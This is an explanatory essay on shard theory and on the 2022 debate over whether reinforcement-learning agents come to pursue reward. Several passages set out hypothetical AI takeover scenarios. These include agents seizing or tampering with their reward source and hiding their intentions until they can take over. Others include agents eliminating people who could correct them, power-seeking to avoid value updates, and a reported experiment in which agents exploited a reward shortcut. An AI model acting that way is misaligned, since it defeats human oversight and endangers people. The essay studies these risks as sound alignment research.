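# Shard theory's 2022 claims and how its authors later judged them

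## Reinforcement learning and the argument the authors were answering

Shard theory is an account of how learning agents, both people and AI systems, come to have values. Quintin Pope, Alex Turner and a few collaborators worked it out in 2022, mostly in posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where researchers discuss how to get AI systems to do what people want. The theory concerns reinforcement learning, in which a training process uses a number called reward to shape an agent. It holds that the trained agent generally does not pursue reward, and that values form as many separate influences on decisions, called shards, each active in situations like those in which reward strengthened it. Pope and Turner developed these claims to counter an older argument that a capable enough agent trained by reward will try to seize the source of the reward.

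### How reinforcement learning works

A dog can learn to drop its ball in a basket if its owner gives it a treat whenever the ball lands there. At first the dog wanders about, barks, chews the ball and occasionally drops it in the basket by chance. After some weeks it trots to the basket whenever it has the ball.

In reinforcement learning, the dog's way of turning what it sees into what it does is called its policy, and the treat is called the reward. In an AI system, the policy is a neural network and the reward is only a number. That number comes from a grader, which may be a person, a program that runs tests, or another network that imitates human ratings.

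Credit assignment is the process that determines which actions a reward strengthens in the policy. In the minute before the treat, the dog barked, turned left, picked up the ball, dropped it and looked at its owner, and any of these could have earned the treat. Credit assignment is usually crude. It strengthens more or less everything that came shortly before the reward, and relies on repetition to separate the actions that earned it from the rest. The dog barks no more often before a treat than when no treat follows, so in the long run barking gets no net strengthening.

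A common family of training methods, policy gradients, does this by arithmetic. When the agent takes action a in situation s and the grader returns reward R, the training program changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · R · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here πθ(a | s) is the probability the network gave that action in that situation, and α is a small step size. The last factor is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and R sets how far to move. If the network had a one-in-ten chance of going to the basket, a reward of 1 raises that chance slightly, a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged and a negative reward lowers it. In practice, programmers usually subtract the average reward from R first, so that an action becomes more likely only when it does better than usual. The program that updates the network uses R, but the network itself need not observe it.

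Basic policy gradient methods are model-free, meaning the network learns what to do without a separate component that predicts the results of its actions. A model-based agent has such a component and plans with it. A dog that heads for the basket out of habit behaves like a model-free agent, while a dog that has worked out that the treats are in a tin on the shelf and considers ways to reach it behaves like a model-based one. Some agents get their model from the designer, as the Go-playing program AlphaGo got the rules of Go. An agent acting in the real world has to learn its model because nobody can write one down.

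The difference matters to the dispute over reward because a designer can program a model-based agent to choose the plan with the highest predicted reward. A model-free network has no such instruction, so any aims it has must come from training. Turner's 2022 essay on reward dealt with the model-free case.

Chatbots are more complicated because their developers first train a network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text (pretraining), and then apply reinforcement learning to make it produce answers that score well. In June 2023, Pope said on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research, that he thought most of a model's cognition comes from prediction, with "a little bit of RL on top", and that human brains work in much the same way. So when reinforcement learning begins, a language model, unlike a dog, has already been trained on text about rewards and about fictional AIs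 that grab the reward button.

### The argument from reward maximisation

The older argument is that training keeps whatever changes to the network bring more reward, so training a capable enough network for long enough produces an agent that tries to get reward. Such an agent would notice that its reward has a physical source, such as a button or a memory cell, and that controlling the source would bring more reward than doing the work. It would also notice that people would object, which would give it a reason to hide the plan and make sure nobody could ever undo it.

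Parts of this argument are much older than shard theory. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) raised the possibility that agents acting broadly enough could tamper with the machinery that computes their reward and award themselves a high score "by fiat", as when a board-game player interferes with the sensor that counts the points. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treated this more formally. In one of its hypothetical cases, an agent that should be learning whether its job is to gather rocks or diamonds finds that it gets more reward by rewriting its reward function and avoiding correction. The paper reasoned that people can see how such tricks raise reward, so an advanced system designed to maximise reward could see it too. Pope and Turner would question whether ordinary training produces a system that maximises reward, as this reasoning requires.

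*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives the most careful version of the argument and spells out its assumptions. It appeared in *AI Magazine* that August, a month after Turner's essay, so Turner cannot have been replying to it.

Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, described the set-up in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera watches the box, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent has to work out what its reward depends on. Its observations so far fit both the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box (Cohen's "distal" model) and the hypothesis that reward equals the number the camera captures (the "proximal"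 model).

An agent that comes up with hypotheses at least as well as people do will think of both. If it also plans rationally under uncertainty, has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis and can test it easily, it will run the test, for instance by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the lens. The reward will match the number on the paper, and from then on the agent will judge that its best plan is to control what the camera sees permanently.

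Two further assumptions lead from there to catastrophe. One is that an agent with enough ways of acting can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. The other is that a very advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one, here humanity, in any contest it is possible to win. Cohen's agent always has a reason to take more energy, because more energy makes its control of the camera slightly more secure, even if it only cuts the chance of failure from one in a million to one in ten million. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, written for general readers, describes an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person over its camera. The agent might then eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph, and it eventually leaves people no energy to grow food.

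Cohen did not think every reinforcement learner would do this; the worry is about agents that make long plans in a world they have to learn about. He thought a chess program would never test the explanation involving a computer on Earth that simulates chess, because "I get reward for winning at chess" is so much simpler. An agent that cares only about the next few rewards also has little reason to run the experiment.

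The paper starts from an idealised agent that uses rewards as information about its goal, which leaves open why a trained network should resemble that agent. Cohen addressed this question in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay for a prize competition. Cohen considered an agent placed in one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty plays of each. To do well, it must use the early plays to find out what earns reward and the later ones to earn it, which Cohen argued is deliberate reward optimisation. Cohen concluded that an agent that does well across very many environments must be capable of such optimisation, and that it will then consider the same strategy elsewhere and find that it works there too.

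A good player clearly has to track the score, but that doesn't mean it would rather forge the score than win the game. Cohen's argument also needs a strategy learned in games to spread to everything else, which the essay makes plausible but doesn't demonstrate. Cohen was more confident than this. Using estimates he deliberately tilted towards optimism, he gives only a 10% chance that the paper's assumptions would reliably fail for the agents in question, and arrives at a chance of at least 39% that advanced AI ends in existential catastrophe.

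Eliezer Yudkowsky is harder to classify. In June 2022, seven weeks before Turner's essay, Yudkowsky posted the "List of Lethalities", a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, hosts an edited copy, *AGI Ruin*. Turner later cited the list as a prominent example of predicting doom from reward optimisation, and several of its entries do sound like that. Yudkowsky argues that when humans generate the reward, one way for an AI to get a high reward is to deceive, corrupt or replace them. Yudkowsky also argues that an AI that had learned to want precisely a high reward signal, and optimised strongly for it, would kill its operators and keep "control of your reward button forever after".

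But in the same list, Yudkowsky denies that training reliably produces such an AI. He says that training hard on an exact loss function (the number that training tries to reduce) does not create an agent that keeps pursuing that function in new circumstances. His evidence is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures that use contraception. Turner's essay uses evolution to make the same point. Yudkowsky's claim about reward is therefore mostly conditional: if you did succeed in pointing an AI at its reward, that would be fatal, and current methods offer no known way to point it at anything better. Someone could accept all of this and still agree with Turner that trained agents do not end up wanting reward.

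*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) restates the argument for an agent that can write to the memory location where its reward is stored. A smart agent motivated by reward would correctly conclude that writing to that location is all it ever needs to do. Since humans would shut it down if they discovered the tampering, it would hide its intentions until it had a workable plan for taking over. On this account, good behaviour beforehand proves little, because the agent may pursue ordinary rewards only to avoid suspicion.

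### The authors and their publications

When he discussed the theory on AXRP, Pope was a PhD student at Oregon State University, applying language-processing techniques to biological data. Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, according to CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*. Turner's doctoral work was on reinforcement learning theory and included proofs that optimal policies tend to seek power. It treated reward as the agent's goal, so Turner was arguing partly against that earlier work.

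The core texts are in *Shard Theory*, a series that Pope, Turner, Charles Foster and Logan Smith began on the Alignment Forum in July 2022. David Udell, who wrote the best short overview, belonged to "Team Shard", a group within a training programme for alignment researchers. Most of the dates below come from LessWrong's *Shard Theory* topic page.

- 7 July 2022: Turner, *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*.
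- 25 July 2022: Turner, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the main statement of the claim about reward.
- 11 August 2022: Udell, *Shard Theory: An Overview*.
- 4 September 2022: Pope and Turner, *The shard theory of human values*, the main statement of the claim about shards.
- 6 October 2022: Turner, *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a story of how training might produce an AI that cares about diamonds.
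- 13 and 20 October 2022: critiques by Nate Soares of MIRI and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller.
- 19 December 2022: Lawrence Chan, *Shard Theory in Nine Theses*, a summary with a critical appraisal.
- 1 and 11 March 2023: Turner's team turns to experiment, with a post of predictions and then a study of a network that solves mazes.
- 13 May 2023: the team's work on steering the language model GPT-2-XL by changing its internal activations.
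- October 2024: Turner looks back on the theory.
- 2025: Turner returns to the claim about reward in the light of newer language models, and withdraws one of the original arguments.

### Predictions, retrodictions and framings

People who disagree about shard theory often disagree about what sort of thing it is, and three terms help describe the options. A prediction says in advance what will happen, and some possible result would count against it. For example, somebody who trains the dog with treats only indoors might predict that it will ignore a basket in the garden. In *Shard Theory: An Overview*, Udell (2022) aimed to predict which values a network will learn from a given schedule of rewards.

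Udell offered a retrodiction, which is an explanation of something already known. Most people never take heroin, though they know that it would massively activate the brain's reward circuitry. Udell's explanation is that people foresee what a strong craving for heroin would do to their existing values, and those values lead them to avoid the drug before a craving can form. Udell argued that this avoidance would be inexplicable if people simply sought reward. A retrodiction is some evidence for a theory, but weaker evidence than a prediction, because the theorist knew the answer while building the theory. The view that people seek reward may also explain the avoidance better than Udell allowed, since addiction could well lower a person's total reward over a lifetime.

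Udell admitted that one of shard theory's retrodictions had failed. Adults get better with age at recognising which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any new punishment. Shard theory doesn't explain this well, because it places credit assignment in simple, hardwired circuits that should not improve as a person grows wiser. Udell wrote that such unsolved puzzles might turn out to falsify the theory.

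A framing is a way of describing a subject that directs attention to some questions and away from others. Someone who adopts the shard framing asks which influences on a system's decisions were strengthened, and in what situations, instead of asking what the system's goal is. No experiment can refute a framing. Researchers can only find out whether it leads them to good experiments, and a framing that never produces a testable prediction may survive for years because it sounds right. LessWrong and Udell both use a fourth term, "research program". People who use that term commit to looking for predictions but don't claim that any exist. In August 2022, Udell guessed that the attempt would probably not succeed.

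## The 2022 claim that reward is not what trained agents pursue

Turner later called *Reward is not the optimization target* the most important post he wrote in 2022. It makes three claims that readers easily confuse. Turner numbered only two of them and later said he should have singled out the third as well.

The unnumbered claim is that the definition of reinforcement learning does not determine what a trained agent wants. Turner quoted a standard textbook that defines reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", and he thought many people took this to settle the matter. But the training program uses reward to change a network. What the network ends up aiming at, if anything, is a separate question that requires argument or experiment to answer.

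Turner also claimed that reward functions do not express goals. Designers usually treat a reward as a measure of how good an outcome is, so that a reward of 1 for a tidy room means a tidy room is worth 1. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counted a stronger form of this view, that every goal amounts to maximising some reward signal, among the dogmas that have shaped the field. Turner held that a reward is better understood as a dose of training. A dog's owner may give treats for each step towards the basket to build a habit, without caring about the steps themselves. AI designers do the same when they use reward shaping, which Turner cited as the most prominent exception to the usual view.

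The remaining claim is a prediction that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning (which uses neural networks) will not come to "intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". Someone could accept the other two claims and reject this one, since a network might still come to value reward even though no definition requires it. Turner's confidence in the prediction varies within the essay. Turner writes "will not" in the numbered claim and "probably won't" in the heading above the supporting argument, then grants near the end that "we definitely can't rule out" agents that strongly value reward. Steve Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, suggested in the comments that "won't necessarily" would be better. The arguments support something between "won't necessarily" and "probably won't".

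To make the prediction definite, Turner defined a reward optimizer as an agent that "not only gets lots of reward" but also "reliably makes choices like 'reward but no task completion'" over "task completion but no reward". If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer chooses the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. The definition is about behaviour, so the agent need not represent reward internally or search for ways to get it. Ordinary training rarely reveals whether an agent is a reward optimizer, because reward and task completion usually come together. Telling requires a situation where the agent can get the reward without completing the task.

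By this definition, many people may be reward optimizers when it comes to pizza. Turner guessed in a footnote that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza without the pleasure. He doubted that pleasure and reward are the same in the brain and said he did not know how they are related. Still, he thought the example suggested that people are at least weakly motivated by their own experience.

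### What a reward does to a network

Turner's case for the prediction starts with what happens when a reward arrives. A person out for pizza with friends takes a bite, and the taste triggers reward in the brain. Just before that, the person was thinking that the evening would be fun, that the shop was close, and that the slice in front of them was theirs. Credit assignment makes those thoughts more likely in similar situations, but it does not add a thought about reward that the person never had. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would strengthen that thought too, and enough repetition could produce someone who cares about reward for its own sake. Turner called this a path to wireheading.

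The mathematics of policy gradients fits this account. Let τ stand for one complete run of situations and actions, R(τ) for the reward it earns, and Pθ(τ) for the probability that a network with parameters θ produces it. The average reward is

J(θ) = Στ Pθ(τ) · R(τ)

The training program needs the direction in which a small change to θ raises J. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

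∇θ J = Στ Pθ(τ) · R(τ) · ∇θ log Pθ(τ)

A run's probability is a product of the agent's choices and the world's responses. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the part that belongs to the world drops out because θ does not affect it. That leaves

∇θ J = E[ R(τ) · Σt ∇θ log πθ(at | st) ]

where E means the average over runs. Turner gave this formula in the comments on the essay. As in the update for a single action, reward enters only as a multiplier. The program never has to differentiate R, so the network needs no information about where the reward comes from or even that there is one.

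A toy example, which is not Turner's, puts numbers on this. Suppose a robot picks up a piece of trash with probability sigmoid(w·x), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The input x has two features. The first is 1 when the robot sees trash, and the second is 1 when it is thinking about reward. Both weights start at zero, w = (0, 0), which makes the probability one half. The robot sees some trash, has no thought of reward, picks the trash up and gets a reward of 1. So x = (1, 0), and with a step size of 1 the update is

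Δw = 1 · 1 · (1 − sigmoid(0)) · (1, 0) = (0.5, 0)

The next time the robot sees trash, it picks it up with probability sigmoid(0.5), or about 0.62. Only the trash weight has grown, and further rewards of the same kind will never change the other weight.

The result depends entirely on the zero in the second entry of x, which is an assumption about the robot. Turner expected someone to ask why an agent early in training wouldn't think "putting trash away will lead to reward" and have that thought strengthened. He replied by asking why an agent in a blue room wouldn't think that putting trash away leads to blue walls. In his view, nobody had given a reason to consider either thought.

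Like the dog's barking, a thought about blue walls would get no net strengthening if it did occur, because the walls are blue whether or not the agent earns reward. But training would strengthen an accurate thought about which action brings reward, because in every task that thought would come before rewarded actions more often than before unrewarded ones. Turner's reply therefore works only if agents start out without such thoughts, and in 2025 he accepted that pretraining can supply them.

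Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-time LessWrong contributor, described in the comments how an agent might come to consider pursuing reward anyway. If the agent received its reward as an input, and was curious, it would wonder what the number was, notice that it varied with its own behaviour, and ask whether trying to raise it was good or bad. It might answer "bad" at first, but an agent slightly more inclined to answer "good" would earn more reward, so training would push it towards that answer. Pope objected that a policy gradient only reinforces what the agent has tried, so if the agent never answers "good", no reward can strengthen that answer. Matthew Gray, another commenter, thought Pope had dismissed the idea too quickly, because if the network's parameters already affect how much it acts for the sake of reward, the gradient will adjust them.

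Turner replied to Gray that a reward-seeking motive would gain little strength once an agent had learned other habits. The toy example supports this. Once the trash weight has reached 5, the robot picks up trash 99.3% of the time. If a thought about reward appears only then, the next reward adds less than 0.007 to its weight, compared with 0.5 at the start. So the order in which an agent learns things matters a great deal. This protection lasts only while the old habit keeps earning the reward. If the habit fails in a new situation, a thought about reward could still gain much more weight.

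The original essay had made the stronger claim that agents which don't think about reward before getting it "will not become reward optimizers", because credit assignment would have no reward-related computations to strengthen. On 15 November 2022 Turner withdrew the principle behind this claim, that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, saying it was not true of policy gradients in general. The principle seems plausible from the toy robot, where a feature that stays at zero gains no weight. But training a real network also changes the layers that compute the features, and can create a motive that was not there before. Turner's replacement text allows for this, and maintains only that the most direct way to become a reward optimizer is to already be making some decisions for the sake of reward. The essay therefore no longer argues that such agents can't become reward optimizers,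 only that this isn't the most likely outcome.

### The target of training and the target of the policy

The final formula in the derivation above is exactly the gradient of average reward, so a training program that follows it climbs towards higher reward. In that sense reward is the algorithm's optimization target, which Turner's title obscures.

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who agreed with much of the essay, recommended in the comments discussing the algorithm's target and the policy's target separately, and avoiding the phrase "the RL agent's" target because it could mean either. He disliked the title because it implied there was only one target, and predicted that reinforcement learning researchers would mostly give sensible answers if asked about the distinction. He compared Turner's position to observing that humans do not aim at genetic fitness and concluding that evolutionary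 biologists are wrong to describe evolution as optimising for it.

The exchange had begun with *Reward is Enough*, a paper in which several well-known reinforcement learning researchers hypothesised that maximising reward is enough to produce general intelligence. Turner had called its thesis an obvious error. Ngo replied that training for reward could produce intelligent behaviour whether or not the resulting policy cared about reward. Turner reread the paper, agreed that he had misunderstood part of it and withdrew the comment, though he still thought the paper missed the key points.

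Ngo was right about the title. Once the algorithm's target is distinguished from the policy's, as he proposed, the textbook definition correctly describes the algorithm. Turner's claim about definitions is then that the policy's target can't be inferred from the algorithm's alone. This is true, and it matters to anyone who has made that inference, but it is less of a discovery than the title suggests. It also neither supports nor weakens the prediction about trained agents.

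Ngo also questioned the practical advice Turner drew from the claim about reward functions. Turner had told alignment researchers to stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximise, and to ask instead what kind of thinking a given pattern of rewards would produce. Ngo pointed out that people can often guess the answer. Rewarding an agent for lying to people, for example, will tend to make it less honest, so improving the rewards is still worthwhile. Turner accepted this common-sense version, but he doubted that anyone knew enough about how rewards shape thinking to say that a more sophisticated reward signal would produce a better agent.

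### Convergence theorems and exploration

Convergence theorems appear to count against Turner's prediction. They give conditions under which a learning method is certain to reach the policy with the highest possible reward. If real training met those conditions, and pressing the reward button brought the most reward, the agent would end up pressing it.

Turner illustrated this with value iteration, a method that keeps a table of how much reward can follow from each situation. At every step, it updates each situation's value using the values of the situations it can lead to. Suppose cocaine is enormously rewarding and the nearest supply is on another continent. After enough steps, the value listed for your current situation will include that distant reward, and the best policy will be to go and get the cocaine. People's learning does not force them to do this. Turner's explanation was that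 the theorems assume thorough exploration, which real agents avoid. An AI that tried every available action would soon destroy itself, so a sensible one would leave some untried, possibly including wireheading.

Earlier theory on policy gradients confirms that the assumption matters. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proved that gradient ascent eventually reaches the best policy in a simple setting where the policy has separate parameters for each action in each state. The proof requires that training has some chance of starting in every state, and the paper conjectured that the number of steps needed could still grow exponentially with the number of states. Under the same condition, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proved that the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. *Global Optimality Guarantees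 For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) showed that gradient methods can fail without this condition. In its example, an agent always starts at the left-hand end of a chain of states, and gradient methods can get stuck on a poor policy.

But Turner went too far in writing that the theorems fail to apply "even in spirit". *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* also notes that many applied papers assume a varied set of starting states, which researchers can arrange by restarting the agent in different places. Oliver Sourbut similarly commented on Turner's essay that much of the purpose of reinforcement learning algorithms is to explore enough, and that resettable simulators make this easy.

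Even without the guarantee, a particular agent could find the reward button, because it doesn't have to visit every state to do so. It might come across the button early, or work out from other knowledge what the button does and go straight there. The point about exploration defeats the argument that training must produce an agent that seizes its reward, but we can't use it to estimate how often training will produce one.

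### Selection for reward

A more informal argument holds that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replied that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that evolution made creatures devoted to maximising their genetic fitness. This reply shows that the inference is invalid but leaves open whether the conclusion is true. Turner added that the selection argument would be too weak even if reinforcement learning did produce reward optimizers.

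His more constructive reply was that selection for reward is also selection for whatever goes along with reward. In a training environment where the agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, every agent that scores well also reaches a red object. Selection is equally strong for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects, so a reward optimizer has no advantage over an agent that just pursues red objects.

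The argument depends on the "if and only if" condition, which few real graders satisfy. Lukas Finnveden, who also commented on the essay, considered an AI trained on human ratings that can nearly always do slightly better by working out what will make the person give a high score. In this case, an agent that models the grader outscores one that only does the task, repeatedly and throughout training. Byrnes replied that other pressures, such as a penalty on complicated networks, could still favour the agent with the lower score. That is possible, but the outcome would then depend on the details of training, whereas Turner's red-object case made the two agents look tied from the start. When an agent can predict the grader's mistakes, training does select for predicting the grader. This does not establish that the agent would also give up the task for the sake of reward, as Turner's definition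 requires.

### Why an agent might refuse to press the button

Turner's other argument concerns agents that understand how they are trained. An AI that has learned to care about putting trash away might discover that pressing a certain button triggers credit assignment. It could foresee that pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to press it, and that after enough presses it would stop putting trash away. That outcome is bad by its current values, so it would not press the button. The same reasoning applies to nearly any other value the agent might have learned. Turner thought this was why people usually don't wirehead, and Udell gave the same explanation for why people avoid heroin.

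The agent must acquire some other value and understand the effects of the button before it gets a chance to press it. Turner considered an AI that presses the button early in training while trying things out, so that credit assignment makes it more likely to press it again. He proposed keeping the button out of the AI's reach until it can understand the consequences, as parents keep cocaine out of the crib. This may be good advice, but it implies that the outcome depends on precautions by the trainers.

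A recent experiment suggests that the precaution is necessary. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes agents that earned reward by relieving simulated needs, much as eating relieves hunger. The experimenters trained them with PPO, a common policy gradient method. When the agents had an easy action that reset their needs directly, they learned to use it and stopped solving the task, although solving the task would have earned more reward. The researchers then tried a reward designed by an automated search. A reset action that agents could use without penalty also ruined learning with this reward, and the agents did worse than ones trained on the task alone.

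These agents behaved much as Turner's account of reinforcement would predict. They happened on an easy source of reward, and the reward strengthened the habit of taking it. They were not good at maximising reward, since they passed up the larger amount, and it is debatable whether they got enough to meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. But they took reward instead of doing the task, and nothing suggests that they had to think about reward first. An argument that relies on agents not thinking about reward therefore cannot rule out this kind of failure.

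In the comments on Turner's essay, he and Jacob Cannell debated the other half of the argument, which concerns agents that do understand how reward changes them. Turner imagined an agent used to getting a reward of 1 for raspberries that then comes across a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. He suggested that the agent might stay out of the maze because eating the blueberry would retrain it to want blueberries. Cannell found this combination of abilities bizarre. He argued that an agent that can predict how a reward will change it can also predict the reward, and that any sensible planner would go and get the blueberry. He was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, would do so. Turner replied that he had only meant to show that an agent could avoid such a "vice", and was not sure when one would.

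Both outcomes are possible, depending on how the agent makes decisions. An agent that chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward goes for the blueberry, while one that judges plans by values it learned earlier may not. Turner's argument assumes the second kind of agent, which is close to assuming his conclusion.

Even if the argument is correct, the agent may still take control of the button. In a remark that Turner included as a footnote, Pope said that an AI with other values would probably want to control it "if only to ensure its values aren't updated in a way it wouldn't endorse". Pope called this power-seeking, as distinct from reward-seeking. The distinction may matter little to people who had been relying on the button to correct the AI.

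### The limits Turner placed on the claim

Turner still expected generally intelligent trained agents to have "secondary, relatively weaker values around reward", which would form after the agents had learned to care about other things. He thought the best evidence for stronger reward-seeking was that some humans care about reward a great deal.

Turner also made an exception for AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its world and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. He agreed that AIXI would kill everyone and wirehead forever, unless its reward never varied. He thought this was irrelevant in practice, because AIXI is defined to maximise reward and he knew of no real training method that produces something like it in the limit. Cohen's argument starts from a similarly idealised agent, so the two sides disagree more about whether training would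 ever produce such an agent than about how it would behave.

Another of Turner's hedges supports Cohen more strongly. If an agent trains on many unrelated tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, each task strengthens its own skills only some of the time, while all of them might strengthen thoughts about reward. Cohen's case about an agent facing one unfamiliar video game after another relies on much the same idea. Turner balanced this by arguing that broad training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. He also noted that starting from a pretrained language model would change an agent's initial computations in a way he had "not yet tried to analyze".

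In 2022 Turner believed the essay's main lessons held for reinforcement learning in general, including the few model-based set-ups he had considered. On 18 September 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO. With that scope, the essay does not address Cohen's worry about agents that use a model of the world to make long plans. The boundary between model-free and model-based methods is also blurry, because a model-free method can train a network that learns to plan internally.

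## The 2022 claim that values form as contextual shards

If trained agents generally don't come to want reward, something else must explain what they do want. Pope and Turner looked for an explanation in humans, the only general intelligence known to learn to care about human welfare. Their September 2022 essay, *The shard theory of human values*, proposes how this learning happens in the brain. Most of their and their collaborators' claims about the values of AI systems extend that proposal to neural networks.

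### What the theory assumes about the brain

One of the essay's three assumptions is that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is locally random at birth. Genes determine its large-scale layout, but the fine connections that will hold a person's knowledge start out more or less random, like the parameters of an untrained network.

Another is that the brain learns by constantly predicting what it will perceive next and adjusting when it is wrong. In *Shard Theory: An Overview*, Udell gives the example of predicting what is at the edge of your vision before you look at it. This self-supervised learning resembles the pretraining of a language model and gradually builds a model of the world.

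The remaining assumption is that the brain does reinforcement learning. Genes build simple circuits that give reward for things like sugar on the tongue.

In July 2022, Turner had already inferred from the first assumption that genes cannot hardcode most human values. Fearing death might have helped our ancestors, but a circuit that produces fear at the thought of death has to connect to the neurons that represent death, and those neurons take on that role only after birth, in places that can't be predicted from the genome. Turner compared this to the problem of an engineer who wants an AI to value trees and must write code before training that will find the trained network's concept of a tree. By the same reasoning, genes could not build a circuit that detects when you are thinking about cheating on your partner or when you believe that somebody outranks you. They could build a crude detector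 for cute faces, because the nerves from the eye always arrive in the same place.

Turner argued that the concept of a person does not form in roughly the same spot in everyone, because the brains of people blind from birth organise themselves quite differently. A circuit connected to the usual spot would miss their concept of a person, and they would fail to develop whatever values depended on it.

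This account is compatible with genes influencing values, many of which are partly heritable. Turner expected the influence to be indirect, for instance through how well a region of the brain learns. But he was very confident that genes have no direct access to learned concepts, a central inference of the original account. In 2022 his estimates of the chance that they do ranged from 3% to 8%. In October 2024 he raised it to 30% because of gradient routing, a new training technique that confines chosen kinds of learning to chosen parts of a network. If genes can do something similar, they could control where a concept forms and then connect a circuit to it.

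### From grabbing juice to planning for it

Pope and Turner used the example of a baby who likes apple juice to illustrate how a value grows. They supposed that genes provide a circuit that gives reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar. At first the baby has no model of the world. She happens to grab a juice pouch in front of her and takes a sip, and the reward strengthens something like "if there is a pouch in the middle of my view, reach for it". This is only a reflex, and it doesn't help her when the pouch is behind her.

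Meanwhile, she has learned by prediction that objects still exist when she can't see them. One day she knows there is juice behind her and happens to turn round. The pouch comes into view, she grabs it by reflex, and the reward strengthens the turn as well as the grab. After many repetitions, she turns round whenever she believes there is juice behind her. Her behaviour now depends on what she believes about the room, not just on what she can see.

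Planning develops last, once the baby has learned to predict what her own movements will do. A habit such as "if this movement will bring juice into view, make it" can then form and be rewarded, and many such habits together form a crude planner. *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* (2024), which checked the account against psychology and neuroscience, summarises the progression as grabbing at the pouch, then moving around to find it, then modelling where it might be.

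By this point the baby has a group of habits that steer her towards juice in different situations, which Pope and Turner called a juice-shard. They defined a shard as the contextually activated computations that result from similar past reinforcement events, and called a single rule, such as the original reflex, a subshard. Shards for other things form in the same way. In CHAI's example, a person is rewarded by seeing a friend smile. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and over time these form a friendship-shard.

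The juice-shard steers towards juice, not towards the firing of the sugar circuit, for the reason Turner gave in his pizza example. The baby was thinking about juice when the reward came and didn't know the circuit existed. When she grows up and learns about it, the shard will oppose a plan to stimulate the circuit with a wire, because she would then drink less juice. But Pope and Turner allowed that some shards do form around pleasant experiences themselves.

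Pope and Turner also called the story speculative, and sugar is the easy case for it. Someone who is embarrassed the morning after sending a drunken text seems to receive a penalty, but genes can hardly have supplied a detector for embarrassing texts. Pope and Turner admitted they didn't know where the penalty comes from. This is a large gap, because many things adults care about are more like embarrassment than sugar.

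### How shards bid for plans

A baby with several shards may want juice and also want to crawl to a friendly adult. If she kept turning from one to the other, she would get neither, so her brain must settle on one plan. Pope and Turner described shards as "bidding" for plans. This is a metaphor: when the juice-shard is active, it affects the planner in ways that made juice-getting plans more likely in the past.

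They did not say how the brain adds up the bids. A minimal formula, which is not theirs, would give each plan p in context c the score

S(p | c) = Σi ai(c) · bi(p)

where ai(c) is how active shard i is in that context and bi(p) is how strongly it favours or opposes what the world model predicts the plan will lead to. An agent that maximises a fixed utility function has the same weights everywhere. Here the weights change with the context.

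This is enough to reproduce how some people avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket so as not to be tempted, which is one of the behaviours Pope and Turner wanted to explain. Suppose a shopper's health-shard always has activation 1 and scores buying sweets at −1. Her sweets-shard scores it at +1, with an activation of 0.3 at the entrance and 2 when the sweets are in view. At the entrance, buying sweets scores −1 + 0.3 = −0.7, so she is against it. In the aisle it scores −1 + 2 = +1, so she buys them. If she can foresee this, the route through the aisle scores −0.7 at the entrance and the route around it scores 0, so she goes around.

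Pope and Turner argued that an agent maximising some fixed combination of sweets, health and leisure would simply decide whether to buy sweets and would have no reason to avoid looking at them. That is correct for such an agent, but economists have other models that do predict this avoidance, such as one in which people overvalue immediate pleasures and know this about themselves. A theorist who is free to choose the formula's activations after seeing what somebody did can also account for almost any choice.

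Udell extended the idea by treating the larger shards as parties to a negotiation. In one example, a student turns down the most prestigious law school she could attend, although the money would serve her other goals, because she expects the school to strengthen an egotistical side of herself she dislikes. In Udell's account, her other shards are using their influence while they still have it. In another example, a drinker carefully avoids bars at some times and binges at others, depending on whether something has brought alcohol to mind.

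Udell also proposed an account of moral philosophy. In this account, shards that negotiate well look for a common rule that each can accept in the situations it cares about, regardless of what the rule implies elsewhere. This would explain why people test moral theories against their intuitions about particular cases, and why they keep finding cases that the theories get wrong. If the negotiation were perfect, the person would act much like someone maximising a single blended utility function. Udell therefore saw shards as the form that a utility function takes in a mind too small to hold a complete ranking of possible worlds.

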